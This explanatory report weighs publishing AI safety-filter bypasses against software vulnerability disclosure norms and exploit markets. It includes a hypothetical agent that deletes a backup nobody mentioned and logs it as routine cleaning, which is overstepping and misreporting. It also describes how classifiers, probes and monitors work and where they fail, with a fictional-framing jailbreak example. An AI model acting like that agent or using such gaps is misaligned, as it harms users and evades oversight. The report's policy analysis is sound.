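# When a bypass of an AI safety filter should be published and when it should be withheld

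## What counts as a bypass, and what can be published about it?

A large language model is an AI system that produces text, code or actions in response to written requests. The strongest models can now give real help with chemistry, biology and computer security, including to people who mean harm. The companies that build them, called developers, therefore add safeguards, which are measures meant to stop misuse. Paid testers, academics, hobbyists and criminals look for ways past these safeguards and keep finding them. Anyone who finds one in good faith has to decide whether to publish all of it, publish part of it, tell the developer, or say nothing.

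Software engineers have argued for decades about a similar choice, whether to publish security flaws. How far their answers apply to AI safety filters depends on what a model with a filter consists of, what counts as a bypass, and how many separate things there are to publish about one.

### One request, several layers

Suppose someone with no scientific training asks a commercial chatbot how to make a chemical weapon, step by step.

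Limiting who can use a model is already a safeguard. In June 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, released one underlying model in two forms (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Claude Fable 5 went to the general public, and Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went to a small number of trusted partners. The person in the example gets Fable, or another developer's equivalent.

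The next layer is refusal training, in which developers train the model itself to decline dangerous requests. The model will almost certainly decline a request this blunt, but training produces only a tendency to refuse, and unusual wording can weaken it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in the company's own set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. That still leaves about one request in twelve for some other layer to catch.

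The other layers are mostly classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests or answers and block those that look dangerous. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes how Anthropic builds them. The developer writes plain-language rules about what is allowed, uses a model to generate examples of allowed and forbidden content, and trains the classifiers on those examples. An input classifier judges the request. An output classifier scores the answer as it is generated, one word fragment at a time, and cuts it off once the score passes a threshold. The input classifier can miss a dangerous request that looks harmless, and the output classifier can miss an answer that looks harmless unless it is read alongside the request. Software errors can also let text through. Anthropic's team traced one apparent complete bypass, reported during testing, to an implementation error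 that let up to 128 word fragments through after the classifier had triggered.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, published in January 2026, describes a redesign that replaced the separate checks with one classifier that sees question and answer together. This more than halved successful attacks by human testers but required 50% more computation. To reduce the computation, Anthropic added a lightweight probe of the model's internal activity, which now screens every exchange and passes only the suspicious ones to the classifier. Testers spent over 1,700 hours on the new system and found one high-risk vulnerability.

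If a request gets through all of this, the developer can still review the logs. Review can reveal a pattern across many conversations that no single exchange would show, and it can lead the developer to shut an account. It depends on keeping records, and the blogger thezvi notes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that anyone who uses Fable must accept 30 days' retention of their data. Its weakness is that it happens after the person has the answer.

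Sharma and colleagues compare such layers to stacked slices of Swiss cheese, whose holes seldom line up. If three layers each missed one dangerous request in ten, independently of one another, only one in a thousand would pass all three. This calculation overstates the protection, because attackers adjust a prompt until it passes every layer at once. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests models, reports in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that, of two models released six months apart, one took 40 times as much expert effort to break as the other. It also found weaknesses in every system it had tested.

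### Jailbreaks, monitor evasions and heuristic gaps

Anthropic treats "bypass" and "jailbreak" as synonyms. This report uses "bypass" more broadly, to mean any way of getting past a safeguard, because many such methods don't involve a clever prompt.

A jailbreak involves a bypass. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) defines a jailbreak as a prompt crafted to get around a system's safeguards and draw out what it would normally refuse. In a harmless example, an AI homework tutor is set up to give hints but never answers. A pupil asks for the answer to a sum, and the tutor refuses. The pupil then asks for a story in which a teacher works the same sum on the blackboard, and the tutor writes out the whole solution.

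Monitor evasion concerns agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with tools such as a browser or a file system. Developers run a second system to monitor them, and an evasion is behaviour that this monitor should flag but does not. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026), OpenAI's monitoring can pause or end an agent's work when it detects possible serious misalignment, and sometimes interrupts legitimate work as well. An agent told to tidy a folder might delete an old backup that nobody mentioned and log the step as routine cleaning, and the monitor might not flag it. The user asked for nothing improper and may never learn that the backup was deleted.

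A heuristic gap is a whole class of inputs that a filter misjudges because it only approximates the line it should draw. For example, a school web filter that blocks pages by telltale words can block a page on breast cancer and let through a betting site that never uses the word "gambling". Learned filters are subtler, but *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), argues that they share the problem because machine learning estimates a boundary from examples, and no model generalises perfectly from them. Such a gap exists before anyone exploits it, and a jailbreak is often just a reliable way to reach one.

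People disagree about what counts as a jailbreak. In a blog post, Willison (2026) quotes the security researcher Katie Moussouris on the finding that led to the suspension of Fable 5 in June 2026. By that account, the model refused a routine security review of code but did closely related work when the researchers described it as repair. The US government treated this as a jailbreak. Willison calls that absurd, since fixing security bugs is among the most useful things a coding model does. Anthropic has also defined the term narrowly. When a researcher coaxed Fable 5 into continuing after it had refused, the company told SecurityWeek that this was not a jailbreak of its safety systems, because separate classifiers guard against the gravest risks whether or not the model refuses.

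### Narrow, universal, and merely annoying

A narrow jailbreak unlocks one or a few blocked requests, while a universal one works across a wide range. Definitions of that range differ. Sharma and colleagues require that a universal jailbreak reliably defeat the safeguards on the vast majority of queries in a specific domain and yield detailed, specific answers. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, sets the threshold at more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. CNAS gives a broader example, an early ChatGPT jailbreak that worked on almost any subject. A claim to have found a "universal jailbreak" is therefore incomplete unless it names the domain.

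Breadth matters most for attackers without expertise, who need many correct answers in a row and cannot tell right ones from wrong ones. As a rough illustration, if a procedure takes ten answers and each has a 75% chance of coming through, all ten come through about 6% of the time. At 95% each, the figure is about 60%. A narrow bypass can still be serious. In a separate post on its cyber safeguards, Anthropic acknowledges that a single output, such as a new critical flaw in widely used software, could be severe enough to require a response by itself.

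Some bypasses reach nothing dangerous, partly by design. Because classifiers make mistakes, Anthropic sets them to block a band of requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. A wide margin catches more dangerous requests but also blocks honest users. The company made the margin wider for Fable 5 than ever before. At launch it blocked nearly everything in biology, so people asking about their lab results or studying for a course were diverted to a weaker model. In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a retrained classifier that cut these diversions by about 85% in the company's tests.

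Anthropic calls a jailbreak minor if it gets only as far as the margin, and at the end of June it put every Fable 5 jailbreak reported so far in that category. The category is sensible, but it is also convenient for the developer and hard for an outsider to check, because a refusal looks the same whether the blocked material is a lethal recipe or a biology lesson. What counts as a bypass can also change over time. A trick for getting help with a lab report counted as a bypass of Fable 5 in July, but by late August users may have been able to get the same help without it.

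### Five things to publish

"Publish or withhold" sounds like one decision. A bypass contains at least five separable pieces of information, and the homework tutor can illustrate them all:

1. **That a bypass exists.** There is a way to get finished answers out of the tutor.
2. **Which models it affects.** It works on this company's tutor and on one rival's.
3. **The class of technique.** It relies on fiction.
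4. **The working prompt.** The exact words the pupil typed.
5. **The harmful output.** The worked solution or, in the serious case, the instructions for the weapon.

People who find bypasses already publish different levels of detail. When UK AISI tested Fable 5 before its launch, the public learned that a jailbreak existed and how far it reached, but not the technique. SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* reported that the testers needed a few hours to get answers to single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws, and about two days to extend this to multi-step work by an agent, but never completed a long malicious task. FAR.AI's leaderboard disclosed one level more. It named four models and estimated what an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak in each. The estimates ranged from $58 for Grok 4.5, where the jailbreak worked in every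 domain tested, to more than $14,000 for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. FAR.AI deliberately withheld some of its attacks.

Maple and colleagues, writing for the industry consortium MLCommons, drew finer distinctions between what to publish and what to withhold. They tested eight open-weight models, which anyone can download and no developer can patch centrally. They published an overall grade for each model, but pooled the results for each type of harm and each category of attack across all eight. MLCommons keeps the prompts, the code and the identity of the specific attacks, and authorised auditors can inspect them there. The team withheld these details partly because nobody can recall a published result, so it judged each release by its worst realistic harm. It was also concerned that developers could train their models on published test prompts and improve their scores without making the models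 any safer. The team also withheld each model's results on each type of harm because it could not yet calculate reliable margins of error for them.

Researchers openly disagree about whether to publish working prompts. *ADVERSA* (2026), a study of how safeguards wear down over long conversations, names the general framings that succeeded but withholds the wording, which other researchers can request. *Blind Compliance* (2026) reproduces a jailbreak in full. The paper's stated reasons are that the text was already circulating freely, that its creator publicly claimed credit for it, and that its language could not be analysed without showing it. That seems fair for a text anyone can find. The reasoning in *ADVERSA* is harder to follow. The study notified no developer, on the grounds that the class of technique was already well known, yet it kept the exact prompts from the public because they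 might help attackers. If so, the study should probably have sent them to the developers who could block them.

The harmful output has the weakest case for publication. Instructions for a weapon are dangerous whichever model produced them, and once published they stay in circulation even after the model is fixed. Their only use is to prove that the bypass worked, and a few trusted experts can check that in private.

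### Who wants what

Different finders want money, credit, a publication, a safer product, or acknowledgement that they were right. Most also want some assurance that the developer will not ban or sue them. The developer wants time to fix the flaw and a say in how it is made public. Other developers may unknowingly have the same flaw and want to hear about it early, but the first developer has no obvious reason to tell them.

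Governments want to hear about bypasses before newspapers do, and they want a way to tell which ones are emergencies. After the June suspension, Anthropic promised to notify US officials of significant jailbreaks. In Britain, information also goes from the government to companies. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes how UK AISI's staff take their findings to the companies, which try to fix the problems and report back.

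Users want to know whether a safeguard works, but they also don't want it to interrupt them, and a hurried fix can bring these two wishes into conflict. The classifier that Anthropic trained after the June report blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it interrupts ordinary coding work more often than the old one did. Attackers need only a prompt that works today on any sufficiently capable model, and if one model refuses, they can try another.

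One intuition about publishing a bypass is that it helps attackers. A person who could never have discovered a working prompt can paste it into a chat window the same day, with little further engineering. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) accept this in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, even though they want much more openness than developers now allow. They warn that a powerful jailbreak posted on social media lets bad actors collect dangerous information before the developer can patch the model.

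The other intuition is that keeping a bypass secret protects the developer. If only the company knows, it alone decides how serious the flaw is and when to deal with it, while customers and legislators go on trusting a safeguard that can be bypassed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that the confidentiality terms in current reporting programmes protect companies' reputations more than public safety. The compromise in software security is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the developer privately and publishes after a fix or an agreed deadline.

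The two intuitions mostly concern different levels of detail, so they conflict less than they seem to. The danger lies mainly in the prompt and the output, while the pressure on a developer comes mainly from public knowledge that a bypass exists and works on a named model. A finder could in principle announce that the bypass works on that model and withhold the prompt and output. But the developer could easily dispute the announcement, because the finder would be withholding the evidence needed to settle the matter.

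## How does software security decide when to publish a flaw?

Software engineers faced the same problem of proof and solved it by setting a date for publication. Under coordinated disclosure, the finder reports the flaw privately to the vendor (the company or project that makes the software) and says when the details will be published. Most proposals for handling AI bypasses borrow from this arrangement. Researchers and vendors argued for more than a decade before they settled on it, and since November 2026 some of its strictest practitioners have been shortening the wait because of AI.

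### From secrecy to a 45-day rule

In the early years of computer networks, people who found a flaw normally told the vendor in private and hoped for a fix, according to the cryptographer Bruce Schneier (Crypto-Gram, 2001). In 1988 the Morris worm, a self-spreading program, disabled a good part of the internet, and the US Defense Department responded by funding a Computer Emergency Response Team at Carnegie Mellon University. Staff at its coordination centre, CERT/CC, collected and verified reports of flaws, alerted the vendors, and published once a fix was available.

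Nothing in this obliged a vendor to hurry, since a flaw was not published until it had a fix. The advisories also gave little detail. On Bugtraq, a mailing list for open discussion of flaws, Corey (1994), in *Pro Disclosure*, endorsed another member's complaint that CERT only ever named a hole and listed the vendors with patches. People running some other version, perhaps built on the same old code, could not tell whether they were at risk. Vixie (1994) replied that telling vendors about a bug before everybody else did some good. But in the typical case Vixie described, many attackers were already using the hole before anybody noticed and told CERT.

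Full disclosure grew out of such complaints. The term now usually means publishing every detail at once without waiting for a fix, though not all of its supporters wanted that. An article from the computing association USENIX (1999) described the aim as giving administrators enough knowledge to judge their own risk, and denied that full disclosure meant publishing exploits, the code that turns a flaw into an attack. Schneier was still making the basic argument years later in *Full Disclosure of Security Vulnerabilities a 'Damned Good Idea'*. He argues that secrecy protects users only if attackers can't find flaws by themselves and vendors will spend money fixing flaws that nobody else knows about, and he believes neither is true.

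Vendors blamed attacks on the publication of flaws. In *It's Time to End Information Anarchy* (2001), Microsoft's Scott Culp accused security researchers of giving criminals the instructions for building worms such as Code Red and Nimda, which had done billions of dollars of damage over the previous year. But Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw behind Code Red about a month before the worm spread, so slow installation of patches contributed at least as much to the damage as careless publishing.

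By then CERT/CC had already adopted a compromise. In a message to Bugtraq, CERT/CC (2000) announced that from 9 October 2000 it would publish flaws 45 days after receiving reports of them, whether or not a patch existed, with exceptions for extenuating circumstances. Neither side was happy. Government Technology quoted Alan Paller of the SANS Institute, a security training body, who objected that "the bad guys don't need 45 days" but conceded that CERT could hardly please everyone. In its current *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, CERT/CC gives practical reasons for its approach. Large organisations already struggle to meet 45 days, so a shorter deadline wouldn't help, and researchers who see no prospect of orderly publication often publish by themselves to pressure the vendor into acting.

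Barton-Cooper and Gleave want AI developers to copy this compromise because it prevents vendors from suppressing a finding indefinitely. It is called coordinated disclosure, but people use the term loosely. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in Google's and other companies' products, uses the term only for arrangements in which the vendor sets the publication date. Its researchers had worked that way for over a decade, according to Google Project Zero (2019), and many fixes took more than six months while some never came. The team has since set the date itself.

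### One report, step by step

Suppose a researcher finds that a photo program, on opening a certain malformed picture, runs whatever code an attacker has hidden in the file.

The researcher writes privately to the vendor with a technical description, a sample picture and a deadline. If the vendor doesn't answer, CERT/CC can step in. Its staff check the report, decide whether to accept it, and try to reach the vendor. CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process* sets the planned publication date at 45 days after the first attempt at contact. CERT/CC may also give early notice to people who can help with a solution or who run critical infrastructure that seems to be at risk. By default, Project Zero refuses to share details early because it has found that doing so leads to leaks and slower patches.

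The public may learn at this stage that a flaw exists. In July 2025 Google's Project Zero began announcing each report within a week of filing it. One line in its *Reporting Transparency* lists a product (Apple's macOS frameworks), a report date (30 October 2026) and a deadline (28 January 2027). An attacker can do very little with that. Such an announcement also avoids most of the trouble that a vague claim about an AI bypass would cause, because everyone knows when the evidence is due.

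The vendor's engineers then confirm the flaw by opening the sample picture and watching the program fail. Until at least November 2026, if a vendor called a report invalid or declined to fix the flaw, Project Zero's practice was to publish the details immediately as an ordinary bug. That seems fair, because a vendor that denies a flaw is dangerous has little ground for asking anyone to keep it secret.

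The flaw then needs a CVE number and a severity score. The CVE number is its entry in the public catalogue of known flaws, so that vendors, customers and researchers know they are discussing the same one. CERT/CC prefers vendors to number flaws in their own products, but does it for them if they decline. The severity score, called a CVSS score, runs from 0 to 10. To calculate it, an analyst answers fixed questions, such as whether an attacker can attack over a network, whether the victim has to click on something, and what the attacker can then read, change or shut down. A flaw like the one in the photo program would typically score 7.8, which counts as high, while 9 and above is critical. Government agencies publish the numbers in bulletins for the people who must act. CSA Singapore's *May 2026 Monthly Patch* (2026), for example, lists a flaw in Microsoft's Azure DevOps service with the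 maximum score of 10.

The vendor writes a patch, tests it, and releases it with an advisory, a short notice of the flaw, the affected versions and the remedy. Users may still have to wait for a fix. Willis (2025), also of Project Zero, describes one such delay, the "upstream patch gap". If the photo program relies on an image library that somebody else maintains, the library's maintainers may fix the flaw long before the program's makers pass the fix on. Each user then has to install it.

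The rules for when the researcher then publishes have just changed. Under Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy*, a vendor had 90 days to produce a patch, and the details came out 30 days after the patch did, so a patch on day 83 meant publication on day 113. On 13 November, *Policy and Disclosure* (Silvanovich, 2026) replaced this with a single date, 90 days after the report, regardless of when or whether the vendor releases a patch. A vendor that patches on day 47 now gives its users 43 days to install the fix before the details appear, and one that patches on day 83 gives them a week. Three days later, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) announced shorter deadlines for flaws that its own models find in other people's software.

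| Who sets the deadline | In force in early December 2026 | Change already announced | If attackers are already using the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Zero | 90 days | 60 days from 2 February 2027, 30 days from 3 January 2028 | 7 days, under a separate Google policy |
| CERT/CC | 45 days, as in 2000 | None | May publish sooner |
| Anthropic | 90 days | For reports from 1 January 2027, 30 days if severity is high or critical and 45 days otherwise | 7 days |

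The two companies disagree about whether severity should affect the deadline. Anthropic gives vendors less time for the worst flaws. Silvanovich argues that the deadline should be the same regardless of severity, because severity changes how much harm a flaw can do, not how likely attackers are to find it. Silvanovich's position seems stronger. When a flaw is severe, delay does more harm, but so does publishing without a patch, so severity alone doesn't determine whether the deadline should be shorter or longer. Severity is much more useful for deciding which flaw a vendor should fix first.

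### Does the pressure work?

Project Zero publishes a flaw if the vendor hasn't fixed it within 90 days. By 29 July 2025, the team had logged 2,131 reports under this rule and published 95 of them with no patch available to users, so vendors met the deadline about 95.5% of the time. It had granted exceptional extensions in ten cases. One vendor's response time improved by 40% over seven years. These are the team's own figures, and they have no comparison group. The team also acknowledges that some vendors have prioritized its reports at the expense of everyone else's.

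In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), the economists Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang tested the effect more carefully. They used records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, the company that hosted Bugtraq, to compare how quickly vendors patched flaws before and after the public knew of them. On any given day, a vendor that still had no patch was nearly two and a half times as likely to release one if the flaw was public. Vendors also patched severe flaws faster, and open-source projects were quicker than makers of closed software. The disclosure result is good evidence that publicity makes vendors patch faster. It is slightly weaker evidence for deadlines, which work by making vendors expect publicity.

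In *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* (2004), Eric Rescorla doubted that faster patches leave users safer. He argued roughly that when a researcher reports a flaw and the vendor patches it, attackers learn of it from the announcement and attack users who haven't installed the patch, doing harm *C*. If the researcher had kept quiet, attackers might have found the flaw anyway, with probability *p*, and used it in secret to do a larger harm *H*. Reporting reduces the expected harm only if *p* × *H* is greater than *C*. If secret attacks do five times as much harm, for instance, reporting helps only if attackers had a better than one-in-five chance of finding the flaw on their own. In a program with a huge number of flaws, the chance that attackers find the same one as the researcher could be far lower.

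Rescorla therefore looked for signs that the number of undiscovered flaws was falling. Using a public database of flaws in four operating systems, Rescorla could not rule out that people kept finding flaws at a constant rate for years. If so, finding and fixing flaws had not measurably reduced the number that remained.

*Milk or Wine* (2006), by Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter, found evidence that the supply of undiscovered flaws in a program can shrink. The study traced flaws in the operating system OpenBSD to the versions that introduced them, across fifteen versions and seven and a half years. Of the flaws reported in that time, 62% had been present since before the study began. People reported these old flaws less often as time passed. The decline was statistically significant but slow, and the median lifetime of an old flaw was at least 2.6 years.

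The studies conflict less than they first appear to. Rescorla didn't detect a decline, but there may still have been one. Ozment and Schechter found a decline in a system whose developers are unusually devoted to security, and reports might have fallen partly because people had stopped looking. Finding flaws probably makes some software safer over years. Neither study directly measured *p*, on which the case for reporting depends heavily.

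Older evidence about *C* also shows that a patch is itself a kind of disclosure. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006) studied attacks on decoy computers and found that when a vendor patched a previously unknown flaw, attacks on it spiked and then gradually declined.

### When the finder is a government

Intelligence agencies look for software flaws to exploit, and an agency that reports one to the vendor loses a way into its targets' computers. It may also be tempted to keep the flaw secret because it thinks nobody else knows about it. The United States decides whether to disclose such flaws or keep them secret through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose charter the White House published in November 2017.

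An agency that learns of a flaw unknown to the vendor submits it to a secretariat at the National Security Agency (NSA), which sends it to the other agencies with a stake in it. These include intelligence, military and law enforcement agencies, as well as the departments responsible for commerce, energy, finance and the protection of civilian networks. If they disagree about what to do, a review board tries to reach consensus and votes if it can't.

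The board considers how widely people use the product, how likely an adversary is to find the flaw, how much damage it could do, and whether users would install a patch. It weighs these against the flaw's value for intelligence, policing or military operations, and whether the agency could get the same results another way. It also considers how American companies and foreign relations would suffer if the secret came out. The board starts from the charter's presumption that disclosure serves the national interest in the vast majority of cases. If it keeps a flaw secret, it must review that decision every year.

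This process weighs the same terms as Rescorla's inequality, plus the flaw's value to the government. It has a serious gap, because an agency's agreements with contractors or foreign partners can keep a flaw out of review. In 2016 the FBI paid for a way into a locked iPhone, then said it could not submit the method for review because it had not bought the technical details.

Outsiders can't judge how well the board decides. The government disclosed 39 flaws in 2023, ten of which had entered the process in earlier years, according to an official report made public in early 2025. The report did not give the number kept secret. In the best-known failure, which predates the charter, the NSA kept a Windows flaw secret for years and then lost control of it. Microsoft released a patch in March 2017, but in May the WannaCry worm still used the flaw to disable computers around the world, including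 in British hospitals.

### What the norm takes for granted

Any of these deadlines makes sense only if the flaw meets several conditions. It must be discrete, so that it can have one number and people can agree when it is gone. It must be reproducible, so that the vendor can see what the finder saw. Somebody must own the code, and the finder must know who that is. A patch must be able to remove the flaw, and users must install it. The malformed picture meets all of these conditions, which is why the procedure works smoothly in that example.

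Real software often fails to meet one of these conditions. The Bugtraq members who complained about CERT in 1994 were describing faulty code that had no single owner. Several vendors had inherited it, and some users had no vendor. It can also be unclear whether a flaw has been fixed. Project Zero often had to exchange several messages with a vendor about a single report before they agreed that the flaw was fixed, particularly when the code ran only on the vendor's servers. Under its new policy, Project Zero does not try to settle this before publishing.

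Some flaws cannot be patched. Spectre and Meltdown, which researchers made public in January 2018, came from the way processors speed up their work. Vendors could not quickly replace the chips, so makers of operating systems, browsers and cloud services each had to build workarounds, and Project Zero allowed 216 days instead of its usual 90. CERT/CC also extends its deadline when a fix requires changing a technical standard. The disclosure norm can accommodate such exceptions as long as they are rare.

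### Flaws that AI finds

In explaining its new deadlines, Anthropic names two further assumptions that went unstated for years because nobody had reason to question them: that fixes move at human speed, and that a second person is unlikely to find the same bug soon. A model can now help write the fix, and other models can increasingly find the same bug. Anthropic reports a rising rate of rediscovery, though it gives no figure.

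Similarly, Project Zero now finds several flaws a week in some products where it used to find a few a year. Silvanovich also treats the time from patch to working exploit as practically zero, because models can read a patch and work out the flaw behind it. The new policy therefore dropped the 30 days of silence after a patch, which Silvanovich thinks only gave users a false sense of secrecy. Anthropic is more cautious and will still generally wait 30 days after a patch before publishing full technical details, down from 45.

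These changes affect two quantities in Rescorla's inequality. If rediscovery is becoming common, *p* is rising, and so is the value of finding a flaw first and fixing it. But *C* is rising too, because attackers need so little time to exploit what a patch reveals. It is unclear which is rising faster, and the answer probably depends on how quickly a product's users install updates.

AI also weakens one of Project Zero's older arguments for publishing unfixed flaws. The team used to argue that publication hardly helped attackers, because turning a report into a practical attack took substantial skill, and anyone with that skill could find flaws of their own. Models can now supply much of that skill. Silvanovich still sees short-term benefits in delay, and vendors warned the team that suddenly shortening the deadline would expose unfixed flaws to attackers and that some companies might stop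 trying to meet a deadline they were sure to miss. Project Zero is therefore reducing the deadline gradually from 90 days to 30.

Claude can produce vulnerability reports faster than software maintainers, many of them volunteers, can read them. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* therefore adds duties for the finder. A human researcher generally confirms each flaw before Anthropic reports it, and Anthropic labels the report as AI-produced and includes a suggested patch where possible. Before sending a large batch, Anthropic tries to agree with the project on a pace its maintainers can sustain. A maintainer who is making progress can get another 14 days. One who hasn't replied after 15 days can expect Anthropic to bring in an outside coordinator.

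In November 2026, Anthropic admitted that some of its reports of high or critical severity had passed its own 90-day deadline without being published, and it gave the maintainers another 30 days. Its rules apply only to flaws that Anthropic finds. A separate policy covers reports from outsiders about Anthropic's own systems.

### Six flaws without warning

Coordinated disclosure is voluntary. Katie Moussouris, who created Microsoft's first bug bounty, says in CyberScoop's *Nightmare Eclipse incident shows the researcher-vendor fights may never fully go away* that researchers may report a flaw, keep it to themselves, sell it or publish it, as long as they don't use it to attack or extort people. She considers coordinated disclosure a gift to the vendor.

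Between early April and late May 2026, a researcher using the name Nightmare Eclipse published six zero-days, flaws with no patch available, along with code to exploit them. The flaws were in Windows components such as the Defender antivirus program and BitLocker disk encryption. Attackers used three of the six before Microsoft could patch them. In *A shared responsibility* (2026), Microsoft called such releases "never justifiable" and promised that its Digital Crimes Unit would keep bringing cases against attackers and those who enable them. Many researchers took this as a threat against a fellow researcher.

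According to Paganini (2026), in *Microsoft Calls the Zero-Day Dumps Irresponsible. The Researcher Says Microsoft Started It*, the researcher complained that Microsoft had ignored earlier reports, paid nothing for them, and deleted the account used to submit them. Outsiders can't check this because neither side has published a full timeline. In September the researcher came forward as Abdelhamid Naceri, a former employee of Microsoft's security response team, and gave a different explanation, that the releases were a protest against being dismissed. Burnel (2026), in *Windows Zero-Days*, summarises this later account, in which bounties had never been the issue. Microsoft had accused Naceri of sharing information about a flaw with outsiders, and a German labour court upheld the dismissal.

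Microsoft's customers, who had no part in the dispute, bore the harm whichever side was right. Microsoft could do little to stop it. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, removed the researcher's account, but the code reappeared on a rival site. The number of flaws had grown from six to ten by September, and in November TechSpot's *New Windows zero-day turns Microsoft's own security fix into a path* (2026) reported another.

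## What do exploit markets pay for, and is there a market for jailbreaks?

Naceri gave away code that somebody might have paid for. Brokers buy zero-days and resell them, mostly to government agencies and private contractors, and according to SecurityWeek they typically don't inform the vendor. Criminals trade in zero-days too. It is doubtful that anyone would pay for most jailbreaks roughly as buyers pay for zero-days. This weakens the argument that people who find jailbreaks should be paid because, without a legitimate way to earn money from their work, they will sell it to criminals.

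### How a zero-day changes hands

Suppose the researcher who found the flaw in the photo program decides to sell it. A vendor's bounty programme would pay for a description of the flaw, but brokers' richest customers want a full chain. This is a set of exploits that together take an attacker from, for example, an incoming message to complete control of a phone.

A buyer who has seen the whole exploit no longer needs to pay for it. Customers therefore generally can't inspect an exploit until they have bought it, as d'Antoine (2026) explains from inside the trade in *Introducing the Half-Day*. A broker and a payment schedule reduce the risk. *What Is a Bug Worth?* (Ellis, 2026) gives the terms that Maor Shwartz, founder of the brokerage Q-recon, disclosed at a 2019 conference. His firm took 17% of sales to companies and 15% of sales to governments. The buyer paid nothing in advance, had about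 two weeks to check that the exploit worked, then paid part of the price and spread the rest over three to six months. On a $1 million sale to a government, the researcher would receive $850,000, much of it months later.

Instalments also give the seller a reason to keep quiet, since a buyer is unlikely to go on paying for an exploit that no longer works. Fortune (2016) reported that Exodus Intelligence, an American broker, offered a possible quarterly bonus for silence, because a company that learns of a flaw can patch it and make the exploit useless.

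Several buyers publish what they will pay. Operation Zero, a Russian broker, made an offer in September 2023 that started at $200,000 and said the end user would be a non-NATO country, according to Security Affairs. Crowdfense, based in Dubai, listed iPhone exploits at $5 million to $7 million, according to 9to5Mac.

| Buyer | What it wants | Top published price | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation Zero, 2023 | iPhone or Android chain | $20 million | Security Affairs |
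| Crowdfense, 2024 | Attack by text message that needs no click | $9 million | Ellis |
| Crowdfense, 2024 | iPhone chain | $7 million | Ellis |
| Crowdfense, 2024 | Android chain | $5 million | Ellis |
| Apple, 2025 | Full chain, so that Apple can fix it | $2 million | Ellis |

These prices are offers, and actual sale prices may be much lower. *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026) treats brokers' lists as much weaker evidence than leaked invoices and government statements. It also gives the lists less weight than press reports that the firm Azimuth received $900,000 for the iPhone method the FBI used in 2016. Ellis cites a figure of about $162,000 per exploit from the case of Peter Williams, a manager at a defence contractor who pleaded guilty in 2025 to selling exploits to a Russian broker. Ellis's comparison of this figure with the advertised $20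 million exaggerates the discount, because Williams was selling stolen components and the $20 million was for a complete chain.

### Power, reliability and secrecy

Operation Zero's prices range from $200,000 for single components to $20 million for full chains, so much of the difference reflects how powerful the exploit is. An exploit that works remotely and needs no click from the victim is worth more than one that requires existing access to the device.

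Buyers also pay for reliability. An exploit that crashes the phone may alert its owner, and one that works today may fail after the next update and need repair. Ellis gives the example of a $7 million exploit chain that needs $200,000 of maintenance a month, or $2.4 million a year.

A criminal advert from April 2026 gives an unusually clear price for secrecy. *Sale of a 0‑day exploit for iOS* (Positive Technologies, 2026) reports that the seller wanted $17,000 for exclusive rights to an iPhone exploit and $900 to $3,000 for a copy that others could also buy. Exclusivity therefore multiplied the price of the same code by about six to nineteen. The exploit was probably fake, because $17,000 is suspiciously low for near-total access to a current iPhone, but even a fraudster would want to quote terms that buyers find normal.

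Exclusive access to an exploit is worth paying for only while it lasts. If the exploit is equally useful to its buyer in every month that it works, its value is proportional to its expected life, so one expected to last six years is worth twelve times as much as one expected to last six months.

### How long the secrets last

In 2017 two studies tried to measure this and got quite different answers. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a RAND Corporation study, Ablon and Bogart (2017) examined a private stock of zero-days spanning 2002 to 2016. Outsiders rarely see such a stock, and RAND did not identify who supplied it. Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds* noted that more than half of the flaws were still unknown to the public. Ablon and Bogart estimated that an average of 6.9 years passed between a flaw's private discovery and its public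 disclosure. Outsiders found and disclosed 5.76% of the stock in a typical year, and less than 1% over 90 days.

Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, instead looked for duplicate reports in the records of four widely used products. They defined the rediscovery rate as the share of flaws that a second party had reported independently. Across more than 2,600 flaws, nearly all of high or critical severity, the rate was 12.7%. It was 10.8% for the Chrome browser, 14% for Firefox and 21.9% for Android. For OpenSSL, an encryption library, they found only two duplicates among 57 flaws. These figures revise the team's first version, which had counted some duplicates that Google's automated testing had generated by itself.

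The two studies examined different kinds of flaws. Skilled people collected the RAND flaws for use, so they presumably favoured ones that others would struggle to find, and a flaw that somebody had already reported would not have qualified as a zero-day. The Chrome and Android records contain whatever flaws many bounty hunters, employees and automated tools found, including easy ones.

They also counted different events. Ablon and Bogart counted a flaw as found when it became public. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that this doesn't quite show how often a hostile agency finds the same flaw and also keeps it secret, which is what worries critics of government secrecy. Herr and colleagues counted a flaw as rediscovered when the vendor received a second report of it, which could happen while the flaw was still private. But they could observe this only until a fix came out,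 because people have little reason to report a flaw that everyone knows about. In Chrome and Android, more than 60% of rediscoveries came within a month of the original report.

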